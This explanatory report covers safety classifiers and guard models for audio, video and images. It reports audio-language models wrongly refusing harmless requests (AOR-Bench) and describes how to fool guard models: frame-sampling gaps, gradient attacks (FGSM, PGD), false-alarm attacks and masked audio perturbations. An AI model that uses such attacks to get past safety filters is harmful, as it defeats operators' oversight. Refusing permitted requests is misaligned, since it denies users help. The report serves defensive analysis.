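*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested audio-language models on requests like this. The researchers generated videos of 50 scenes with OpenAI's Sora 2 and kept the soundtracks. For each scene, they produced ten spoken requests that sounded harmful alone but harmless with the soundtrack, which gave 500 recordings. They then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to reach 3,000. Three annotators checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the soundtrack and 95.3% harmless with it.

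All 12 models wrongly refused some of the harmless requests, from 17.8% for Qwen2-Audio to 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-Audio refused 42.8%. The published scores imply that it refused about 41.6% of the same requests when they had no background audio, so adding background audio that made the requests harmless did not lower its overall refusal rate.

These refusals came from the answering models rather than from separate classifiers. Still, a classifier that receives only a transcript would fail this test, because the words are the same with and without the soundtrack. It would either flag both versions or pass both.

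The models seem to have missed the background, rather than detecting it and refusing anyway. The average refusal rate fell for every model when Yang and colleagues supplied a written description of the scene along with the recording. Prompting GPT-Audio to consider the background and the request before deciding lowered its wrongful refusals from 43.0% to 18.0%. That drop alone does not prove better judgement, because refusing fewer requests of every kind would also produce it.

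Background sound is also easy to fake. Someone who wants a harmful answer can play game noises while asking for it. An operator who allows some requests because of their context probably needs to decide which requests to refuse regardless of context.

### Which frames the classifier receives

Video classifiers rarely process every frame, because a one-minute video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 of them, most nearly identical to their neighbours. They usually sample frames at regular intervals instead, so they can miss brief content that falls between the sampled frames.

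Suppose the software takes one frame every two seconds, and a violating shot lasts half a second. If the shot is equally likely to start at any point between two samples, the chance that a sample falls inside it is:

0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25, or 25%

If a video classifier samples one frame every two seconds, it will miss a violating shot that lasts half a second three times out of four. Improving the classifier's accuracy wouldn't help in those cases, because it never receives the violating image. Sampling every half-second would guarantee at least one frame from the shot, but a one-minute video would then need about 120 frames instead of 30. InternVL2, a vision-language model that several video classifiers build on, uses 256 tokens per frame, so the input would grow from about 7,700 tokens to 30,700.

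A cap on the number of frames a classifier checks makes long videos harder to screen. With 20 evenly spaced frames, a ten-minute video is sampled once every 30 seconds, so a half-second shot has a one-in-60 chance of being sampled.

Checking more frames can also produce more false positives. If an image classifier scores each frame separately and the operator blocks the video when any frame is flagged, every extra frame is another chance to block a harmless video. With a 1% false positive rate per frame and independent errors, checking 20 frames would give a false positive rate of about 18% for the video. Errors on neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the real rate would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of frames.

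A single frame also doesn't show what happened before or after it. A person lying on the ground might be resting, acting or badly hurt, and a classifier may need the previous few seconds to tell which. A video guard model can take several frames in order and judge them together, but it still has to infer any movement between them.

*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) addresses the sampling problem by training a small network to divide the video into events. The guard model then receives one frame from each event, however short. This should help it catch a brief violent shot in a long, quiet video, but it may still miss the shot if the network does not recognise it as an event. A single frame from each event also leaves out most of the movement.

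SafeWatch also reduces the work done on each frame by estimating which parts matter for each written policy and discarding the rest. According to Chen and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the visual tokens lowered performance by less than 1%. The full model took 3.9 seconds per video. On Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, it averaged 72.6% accuracy for real videos and 72.0% for AI-generated ones, compared with 43.4% and 44.8% for GPT-4o.

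### A quick pass and a slow one

SafeWatch puts every video through the same analysis, including the many that are obviously harmless. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, save the expensive analysis for difficult cases. SafeLens works in two steps:

1. A vision-language model with 2 billion parameters processes the frames once, without writing anything. A small classifier reads the model's internal values and assigns the video to one of six harmful categories or to "safe". If its confidence is at least 0.9, that verdict stands.
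2. Otherwise, a second model writes a caption for each frame. The vision-language model then receives the frames, the captions and the first step's scores, and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The quick pass takes about 0.04 seconds and the slow one about 5. The test videos took 1.76 seconds on average, which implies that roughly a third needed the slow pass.

The researchers compared several systems on 535 AI-generated clips from the SafeWatch collection. A system had to choose the right category, so calling a violent video "illegal" counted as an error even though an operator would still have flagged it. The last column comes from the published accuracy on safe videos:

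| System | Average accuracy over seven classes | Permitted videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLens, both passes | 76.7% | 20.5% |
| SafeLens, quick pass only | 73.1% | 12.4% |
| SafeWatch | 59.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 9.2% |
| OmniGuard 7B | 47.5% | 14.7% |

SafeLens has the best average, but it wrongly flags more than twice as many permitted videos as SafeWatch. These errors have little effect on the average because the safe class counts only as much as each harmful one, while most real traffic is safe. If one video in a hundred broke the policy and SafeLens caught them all, its 20.5% false positive rate would still mean that fewer than 5% of the videos it flagged broke the policy. The test has only 145 safe clips, and everyday videos may be easier to recognize as safe, but a false positive rate this high would be a serious problem for an operator who blocks videos automatically.

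The slow pass raises average accuracy by only 3.6 points, but it takes more than a hundred times as long as the quick pass and accounts for the rise in false alarms from 12.4% to 20.5%. The quick pass alone might be better for a platform with heavy traffic.

The second verdict is also not fully independent of the first. In one published example, the slow pass labelled a video of a phone screen as safe when it had only frames and captions. After receiving the first step's scores, which pointed to misinformation, it changed its answer and cited those scores as a reason. The new answer was correct, but an operator should not treat the explanation as an independent check on the first step.

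SafeWatch's 59.5% here is well below the 72.0% its developers reported for generated videos, but the two figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues included harmless videos within each harmful category, so a system could earn credit by correctly labeling them harmless. Nahin and colleagues put harmless videos in a separate class and counted only real violations in the other six.

The running times are also hard to compare exactly, because the 3.9 seconds for SafeWatch and the 1.76 seconds for SafeLens come from different papers and different hardware. The number of arithmetic operations is a fairer basis for comparison, and Nahin and colleagues report that even the slow pass of SafeLens needs fewer than SafeWatch.

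Part of SafeLens's accuracy comes from SafeWatch's data, a collection of 2 million videos. Several AI models labelled the videos and people checked samples, but Nahin and colleagues still found plainly wrong labels. They estimated which training videos helped or harmed performance on a separate set, and kept 48,337. Training on these instead of the unfiltered public data raised accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%. However, the method assumes that the labels in the separate set are correct, and those labels came from the same project.

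### When the picture and the sound belong together

SafeWatch and SafeLens classify frames and ignore the soundtrack. A video of a landscape with a voiceover calling for an attack would probably pass either one. An operator can add an audio classifier and flag the video if either the picture or the sound violates the policy. OpenAI does roughly this when it checks Sora 2's frames and transcripts.

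Checking audio and video separately misses harm that arises only from their combination, as it does with images and text. For example, a video might show a recognisable front door while a calm voice mentions that the owner is alone every evening. A rule like AudioGuard's can catch a combination if somebody anticipated it and a detector exists for each half.

### One guard model or several?

The main argument for a single guard model is that it might catch combinations that nobody listed. Zhu and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OmniGuard on more than 210,000 examples covering text, images, video and audio. Larger models wrote an explanation of each correct label, and OmniGuard learned to produce its own explanation with each verdict.

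The results for the 7-billion-parameter version, given as F1, show a clear gain over Qwen2.5-Omni, the general model from which the team built it:

| Test material | OmniGuard 7B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, average of five sets | 77.2% | 66.6% | 69.9% |
| Images, average of three sets | 74.9% | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| Video, SafeWatch collection | 90.9% | 68.6% | 84.2% |
| Video, SafeSora | 71.8% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
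| Audio, real speech (MuTox) | 43.7% | 30.8% | 38.7% |
| Audio, text converted to speech | 87.8% | 78.8% | 81.6% |

The better reason to use one model comes from a further experiment, in which Zhu and colleagues left one medium out of training and then tested on it. Leaving out video lowered F1 on video from 78.9% to 76.6%, and leaving out images lowered F1 on images from 78.3% to 76.8%. Leaving out audio caused no loss. Apparently much of what the model learns about harmful content carries over from one medium to another, which would help an operator who has plenty of labelled text but hardly any labelled recordings.

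Kang and colleagues argue for separate models instead of a single one. Training one model to judge voices, sounds and words together requires recordings with labels for all of them, which are expensive to produce. Different products also need different checks. A voice-cloning service that only needs to know whether a customer has uploaded a public figure's voice can run SoundGuard alone. Separate models are also easier to replace. A developer who retrains a single model to fix its video errors has to check that it still works on text, images and audio.

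No direct comparison settles this. Kang and colleagues did not test OmniGuard, and their evidence against single models comes from general audio-language models prompted to act as judges. The SafeLens comparison does include OmniGuard, whose 7-billion-parameter version averaged only 47.5%. Bias against it seems unlikely, since SafeLens and OmniGuard share an author. But that test required models to identify the exact category. On the simpler choice between safe and unsafe, Zhu and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy on videos from the same collection.

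OmniGuard's supposed advantage with combinations of media has also been only partly tested. Zhu and colleagues paired text with an image, a video or a recording, and OmniGuard outperformed its base model on all three pairings. They did not test a picture and a soundtrack that are harmful only when combined, and the only combined material in its training data was text with images. They acknowledge that writing explanations makes OmniGuard slower than a plain classifier.

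On this evidence, separate classifiers seem safer for harms that an operator can name in advance, such as a public figure's voice or the sound of gunfire. The case for a single model is stronger where the harm depends on how the parts fit together, but that case is mostly theoretical so far. An operator could run the separate classifiers first and send only uncertain cases to the larger model, as SafeLens does with its two passes. That would save a lot of computing, but it would miss the video of the front door, because the image and audio classifiers would each classify their half as harmless with high confidence and the video would never reach the larger model.

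## How can a tiny change to an image change a classifier's verdict?

A digital image is a long list of numbers, and a classifier's score depends on all of them. If an attacker changes each number slightly in the direction that moves the score toward the wrong verdict, the small effects add up to a large one, though a person looking at the image may notice nothing.

### The discovery

Two groups described such attacks in 2013. One approached the problem from computer security. Its paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013), describes software that altered an item step by step to lower its "malicious" score while staying within a set distance of the original.

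The researchers first altered a handwritten "3" until a simple classifier read it as a "7". The brightness changes across the image's 784 pixels totalled at most 5,000 levels, or about 2.5% of the available range, and the altered digit barely resembled a 7. They then attacked research detectors for malicious PDF files, which counted keywords in each file. The attack could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file, but five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear detector. An attacker without the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

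Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant because their scores were almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues changed the search to also favor changes that made a file resemble legitimate ones, it evaded the neural networks more often, which showed that the first attack's failure was weak evidence of their security.

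The second group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), worked on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they looked for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a particular wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label a range of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

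Random noise did much less damage than calculated changes. When the researchers added noise so strong that people could hardly read the handwritten digits, a network still classified about half correctly. Calculated changes about one-sixteenth as strong made the network misclassify every digit.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary images. The pockets would be so small that ordinary testing almost never hit one, yet nearly every image would have one close by. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation that requires only addition and multiplication.

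### How small changes add up

Take a classifier that multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

This is the linear probe described earlier, applied to the image's values x, each between 0 and 1, instead of CLIP's vector. As before, σ turns the score into a probability of a violation. If an attacker adds a list of small changes δ, the new score is:

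w · (x + δ) + b = (w · x + b) + w · δ

The attacker controls only the last term. Suppose no value may move by more than ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. Every change now pushes the score down, and the total shift is:

shift = ε × m × n

where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

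A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.001, and each value moves by 8/255 (eight brightness steps, or about 0.0314) in the direction that lowers the score. Each change has only a tiny effect, but together they lower the score by 0.0314 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 4.7. An image that began with a score of 2.0 (a probability of 0.88) ends at about −2.7 (a probability of 0.06).

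The same image under different limits gives:

| Largest change per value | Shift in score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1/255 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 2/255 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| 4/255 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| 8/255 | 4.7 | 0.06 |
| 16/255 | 9.4 | 0.0006 |

An operator could catch an image that scored just below the threshold by lowering the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues assumed that a sensible attacker would push the score well below it. To catch the image in the 8/255 row, an operator would need a threshold below 0.06, which would probably flag a great many permitted images.

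Random noise fails because its effects mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and all the weights are the same size, the score typically shifts by only about 0.012, so the probability stays at 0.88. The calculated change shifts the score 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image.

Switching the signs of the pixel changes raises the score by the same amount. A permitted image with a score of −2.0, a probability of 0.12, would rise to a probability of 0.94. A linear classifier is therefore as vulnerable to false-alarm attacks as to evasion.

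The formula implies that larger images are easier to attack if the average weight stays the same. But a classifier trained on larger images may well learn smaller weights, because it has more values to add up. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real filter.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That change is much larger than 8/255, but the digits were nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them easily.

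### Measuring the size of a change

A test of a classifier has to state how much the attacker may change the image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how the tester measures the size of the change. Two measures are common.

The maximum measure takes the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

The Euclidean measure squares all the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

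‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The maximum and Euclidean measures of size can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 has a maximum size of 0.031 and a Euclidean size of 12.2. Turning one black pixel white has a maximum size of 1 and a Euclidean size of 1.7. A claim that a classifier resists changes "up to 0.5" is therefore uninterpretable unless the tester states which measure applies and whether the image values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

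The choice of limit also affects the best attack on a linear classifier. Under a maximum limit, the attacker should change every value by the full amount, even those with tiny weights. Under a Euclidean limit, which caps the combined size of the changes, the attacker should change each value in proportion to its weight.

Neither measure matches human vision very well. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change under both, though nobody would notice. A change of 16/255 may be invisible in a picture of gravel but show up as grain in a clear sky. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the maximum measure but called for better measures of how similar two images look. The maximum measure has remained popular largely because it is easy to state and enforce.

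### One step or many

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting the pixels to the score, so an attacker can't read off the signs and can use the gradient instead. For each value in the image, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the network's error would change if that value increased slightly. Anyone with the network's weights can compute it with the same method that developers use in training.

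Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The term ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every image value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is exactly the best attack from the worked example. For a deep network, the method assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate over the whole step, which may not hold.

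This rough method works well. A deep network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The error rate barely changed over that sixteenfold range of budgets, which suggests that one big step soon stops following the network's real slope.

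Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Each step has size α, and Π stands for projection, which returns any value that has moved beyond the budget to the edge of it. Suppose a value starts at brightness 100, the budget is 8 and each step is 2. Four upward steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient changes direction partway, the value can turn back, which a single step does not allow. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same procedure in 2013, with a different measure of distance.

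The result may depend on where the search begins, so testers often repeat it from random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several small images. The resulting altered images were far apart, but the loss was nearly the same for all of them. An image therefore has many adversarial versions, and blocking one does not block the others.

Because the results were so consistent, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their experiments on small images support this, but they acknowledge that the search could have missed a much stronger attack. Developers can also train a classifier on the altered images from either method to make it more resistant.

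### Is the linear explanation right?

Surprisingly, this explanation implies that networks are easy to fool because they respond too simply to small changes, not because they are too complicated. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it with a less linear model, the RBF network, which gives confident answers only near examples it has learned. It still misclassified 55.4% of altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, such models also handle ordinary variation between images badly, so they are not much use as a replacement.

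*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many modern networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. They fell in different regions, and the network's response was less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false.

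This rules out the literal version of the linear account, but the one-step method can work even if the path bends, because it needs only a starting slope that points roughly the right way. The linear account still explains why a change too small to see can be large enough to alter the verdict, though it does not fully describe what happens inside a deep network.

### Why a change made for one model can fool another

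The most worrying early result was that an adversarial example made for one model could also work on another, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes calculated for the first network produced a 5.9% error rate on the second, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that size produced only 2.7%.

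Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point where it ends. Networks that learn the same task from similar data respond similarly, so a change in a direction that causes errors in one will often cause errors in another. This would be hard to explain if the misclassified images lay in tiny isolated pockets, because two separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

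Suppose a second linear classifier also gives the original image in the worked example a probability of 0.88, and its weights are the same size as the first classifier's but differ in some of their signs. If 80% of the signs match, the attack made for the first classifier lowers the second one's probability to 0.30. If 60% match, the probability falls only to 0.74. At 50%, the effects cancel and it stays at 0.88. The attack therefore transfers better when more signs match, and a larger budget can make up for weaker agreement.

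Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models often give the same wrong answer. When a simple linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an altered digit, their answers matched 84.6% of the time. Averaging the answers of 12 similar networks gave little protection. Changes designed to fool just one of them still caused an error rate of 87.9%.

Later research found that transfer is much less reliable between vision-language models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains this by distinguishing changes to the input from changes to a model's internal representation, the vectors it computes from that input. Two models may give the same answers but arrange those vectors quite differently.

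A proof for a simple case shows how a change to an image can transfer between networks when a change to their internal vectors does not. Two networks always give the same output, but the second network's internal vector is a random rotation of the first's, and its final layer undoes the rotation. Any change to the image affects both outputs equally. But a change calculated for the first network's internal vector and applied to the second's typically has an effect only about √(2 ÷ πH) as large as on the first, where H is the number of values in the vector. With 1,000 values, that is about 2.5%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

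To test this on real classifiers, Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the images worked about as well, or slightly worse, on the other networks as on the ones they were made for. Changes to the internal vectors fooled the original network but mostly failed on the rest. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there. The ten networks shared a design and training data, which is close to the best case for transfer, so success rates would probably be lower between classifiers from different companies.

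In vision-language models, including guard models, a component called a projector converts the vision encoder's image vectors into a form that the language model can process. Gupta and colleagues found that separately built models arrange the projector's output very differently. They argue that changing an image therefore works more like changing an internal vector, and that such attacks seldom transfer from one model to another. They found, however, that attacks on internal vectors did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same original, because the vectors remained closely aligned.

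### False alarms in four guard models

Research on guard models has concentrated on evasion. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (KDD 2026), Shi, Yin and colleagues studied false-alarm attacks instead. In their scenario, an attacker posts doctored pictures of ordinary scenes online, and unsuspecting people download them and upload them to an AI service. The guard model then blocks their harmless requests.

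The researchers tested four guard models with published weights, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and a version of LlavaGuard. They took 100 everyday photographs from each of two public collections and altered them with white-box access, using maximum budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The attacker could not know what a user would ask about a picture, so the main test paired each one with ten realistic requests, such as removing the background or reading the text on a van. These requests had not been used to make the changes. The guard models flagged almost none of the original photographs.

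The attack success rates on the unseen requests were:

| Guard model | First collection, 8/255 | First collection, 16/255 | Second collection, 8/255 | Second collection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

Doubling the budget added only 1.7 to 5.3 percentage points, so most of the vulnerability was already present at the smaller budget. With just 100 photographs per collection, differences of a few points between the guard models mean little.

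Knowing the user's request made the attack easier. It succeeded 91.7% to 98.9% of the time on the requests used to make the image changes. The success rate of an earlier method, which relied on guessing likely requests, fell from 96.5% to 68.7% on Llama Guard 3 Vision when the requests were new. Shi and colleagues' method held up better because it changed how the guard model represented the image itself. It still succeeded 75% to 78% of the time in tests without any text.

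The attacker could also try to make the guard model report a particular category, such as violent crime or sexual content, and this worked in 76.7% to 80.6% of the researchers' attempts. The category could determine how severely a service penalizes the person who uploads the picture.

In the earlier example of a million images, 950 of 10,940 flags were correct. If attackers added 10,000 doctored pictures and 78.4% of them triggered a flag, reviewers would have another 7,840 false alarms to check, and precision would fall from 8.7% to about 5.1%.

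Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. They support this with sample pictures and LPIPS, a score of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. The average score was 0.21 at the smaller budget and 0.31 at the larger. They consider both low, but 0.31 doesn't seem obviously negligible, and a test with human viewers would settle the question better. The changes may not need to be completely invisible for the attack to work, since people are willing to share grainy pictures.

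Many services compress or resize images before checking them, which might be expected to wipe out such delicate changes. The researchers tested three common operations on Llama Guard 3 Vision at 8/255:

| Processing before the check | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
| Average smoothing | 61.4% |

JPEG compression stopped fewer than one in ten of the successful attacks, and smoothing stopped about one in five. Both would probably stop even fewer if an attacker designed the changes to survive processing, which the researchers did not do. Smoothing may also blur details that the guard model needs to recognize real violations, but the study does not measure this effect.

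### What low transfer says about closed systems

The altered pictures rarely worked on guard models other than the one they were made for, with attack success rates of 0.7% to 3.7% across all pairings of different models. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' different vision encoders, which fits Gupta and colleagues' explanation. The experiment did not compare the pictures with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of even this small success rate came from the attack transferring between models.

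An attacker who downloads a public guard model, alters a few pictures to fool it and posts them online will probably not fool another company's filter if that filter has its own encoder. A closed system with an unrelated encoder should be safer from this kind of casual reuse than a service that runs a public guard model unchanged, where the attacker has exactly the same weights as the operator.

The low transfer figures are much weaker evidence about an attacker who is trying to achieve transfer, because Shi and colleagues were not trying to achieve it. They regard low transfer as an advantage for the attacker they imagine, a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without triggering its own guard model. They made each image for a single model and tested it only on the other three open models, so the study has no results for closed systems. Work they cite reports high success rates against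 closed commercial models, but those were general vision-language models, not guard models.

A closed system may also be built on a public model. A company might fine-tune a public guard model on its own data and keep the new weights secret, or train a small classifier on top of an unchanged public encoder such as CLIP. In either case, an attacker could develop attacks on the public original. Gupta and colleagues' results for fine-tuned language models suggest that these attacks might carry over to the company's version, although neither study tested this on fine-tuned guard models. If they do, keeping the final weights secret would protect the operator much less than one would expect from the 0.7% to 3.7% figures.

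An attacker also doesn't need to start with a close copy of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute PDF detector on 100 labels from the detector they were targeting, and an attacker can collect labels in the same way from a service that returns a verdict for every upload. Modern image classifiers are far more complex, so imitating one would presumably take many more queries. An operator can make this harder by limiting repeated uploads and by withholding exact scores where developers don't need them.

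## How do adversarial examples for audio and video differ from those for images?

Attacks on audio and images both make thousands of tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction. But people perceive changes to sound differently than changes to images, an audio model may return a sentence instead of a score, and a room or phone line may alter the recording before it reaches the model. Video software discards most of a video before scoring it, so an attack on video must also still work after that step.

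### Samples and sentences

A digital audio recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that track air pressure over time. LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks used in several of the studies below, has 16,000 samples a second, so a ten-second clip contains 160,000 values, slightly more than the 150,528 in the image from the earlier worked example. Gradient methods work on both the recording and the image.

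A speech recogniser builds its transcript one token at a time, and Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, note that Whisper chooses each token from more than 50,000. An attack on a recogniser can be untargeted, where any wrong transcript will do, or targeted, where the recogniser has to produce a sentence of the attacker's choosing. Researchers usually score both with the word error rate:

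word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) ÷ words in the reference sentence

If someone says "meet me at the station" and the recogniser writes "eat meat at the station now", it has substituted two words and inserted one. Dividing these three errors by the five words spoken gives a word error rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert more words than the speaker said. In an untargeted attack, the reference transcript is what the speaker said, and a high rate means success. In a targeted attack, the reference is the attacker's sentence, and the attack succeeds when the rate is 0%.

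Detectors of sounds such as gunfire may label each moment of a recording. *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, a 2025 paper on attacking such detectors, therefore scores an attack both on changing the labels in the targeted part of the recording and on keeping the other labels unchanged.

### Measuring a change in decibels

Tests on images often use a fixed limit such as 8/255. Tests on audio more often compare the change with the recording itself. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) gives the usual formula:

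signal-to-noise ratio = 20 × log₁₀(‖x‖₂ ÷ ‖δ‖₂)

Here x is the recording, δ is the change, and both sizes use the Euclidean measure. The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher number means a quieter change:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Size of the change relative to the recording | Energy relative to the recording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 32% | 10% |
| 20 dB | 10% | 1% |
| 27 dB | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 0.1% |
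| 40 dB | 1% | 0.01% |

This ratio is calculated over the whole recording, so it is the same whether the noise is hidden under a shout or audible in a silent pause. Some researchers calculate it for each short segment and average the results, which helps a little. The ratio also greatly overstates some changes. Slowing a recording down by 1% shifts nearly every sample out of alignment with the original and gives a very poor ratio, though few listeners would notice.

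Better measures of how a change sounds are hard to build. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) describes a model trained for this purpose, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with listeners' judgements, where 1 would be perfect.

### Hiding a change under a louder sound

Psychoacoustic masking is the effect by which a loud sound makes a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in frequency or time. Suppose a vowel has a strong component at 1,000 hertz, and this raises the quietest audible level at 1,100 hertz from 5 dB to 40 dB. A listener would not hear an added tone of 35 dB at 1,100 hertz during the vowel, but would hear it clearly in the pause afterwards. (The numbers are invented, but the effect is real, and MP3 compression uses it to decide which parts of a recording to throw away.)

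To use masking as a limit, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at each frequency. It finds the loud components, works out how far each one raises the hearing threshold around it, and combines the results. The limit on the change is then:

D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) for every time t and frequency k

When the hearing threshold determines how loud a change to the audio can be, the single limit for the whole input is replaced by thousands of separate limits, which are high under loud sounds and very low in silence.

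A masked change can contain far more energy than an unmasked one and still be harder to hear, so ranking attacks by signal-to-noise ratio can put them in the wrong order. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023), the ordinary attack had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.7 dB and the masked attack 7.1 dB, which means the masked attack added roughly 37 times as much energy. Yet 25 listeners judged 36% of the masked recordings clean, compared with 14% of those from the ordinary attack.

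### The speech studies of 2018 and 2019

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used masking against Kaldi, then a widely used speech recogniser. They had white-box access, chose the sentence it should transcribe and fed the altered file directly into the software. The success rate ranged from 91% to 98% across the settings tested, and was highest when the changes could exceed the hearing thresholds by up to 40 dB.

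The researchers asked 22 listeners to transcribe original and altered speech. The listeners' word error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. In a second test, with 30 listeners, masking clearly improved the sound quality, though people comparing the recordings side by side usually still preferred the original.

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a neural network that turns sound into text without Kaldi's separate search for likely word sequences. All 1,000 attempts produced exactly the intended sentence. The 80 people recruited online for the listening tests heard noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference small enough to be chance. They heard noise in 66% of the recordings altered by an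 earlier attack without masking. When people could compare an altered recording directly with its original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The changes were therefore nearly inaudible. A user who hears only the altered clip probably won't notice them, but someone who can compare it with the original has a fair chance.

### What a room does to a perturbation

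In both studies the file went directly into the recogniser. If a loudspeaker plays the file instead, the microphone also picks up echoes from the walls and furniture. Engineers describe a room's echoes by its impulse response, which is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker made one sharp click. The recorded sound is:

recorded(n) = h(0)·x(n) + h(1)·x(n − 1) + h(2)·x(n − 2) + …

Each recorded sample is the current sample plus weaker copies of earlier ones, whose strengths are given by h. Suppose a perturbation changes four samples by +1, −1, −1 and +1, and a wall returns an echo half as strong two samples later. The microphone records those changes as +1, −1, −0.5 and +0.5, followed by echoes of the last two. This single echo halves two of the four changes, and a real room produces thousands of echoes.

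Room acoustics degrade an adversarial perturbation much more than they degrade speech. In simulated rooms, the word error rate of Qin and colleagues' recogniser on ordinary speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%, while the success rate of their masked attack fell from 100% to zero.

An attacker who doesn't know the room can calculate a change that works on average across many simulated ones:

average loss = E_h [ L(f(h ∗ (x + δ)), y) ]

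The symbol ∗ stands for the echo formula above, f is the recogniser, L measures how far its transcript is from the target y, and E_h means the average over rooms. Minimising this average favours changes that still work when the echoes vary, but it also adds more noise. With averaging, Qin and colleagues succeeded in 63% to 65% of simulated tests, but every listener heard noise. Adding masking lowered success to about 50%, and people still heard noise in 83% of the recordings.

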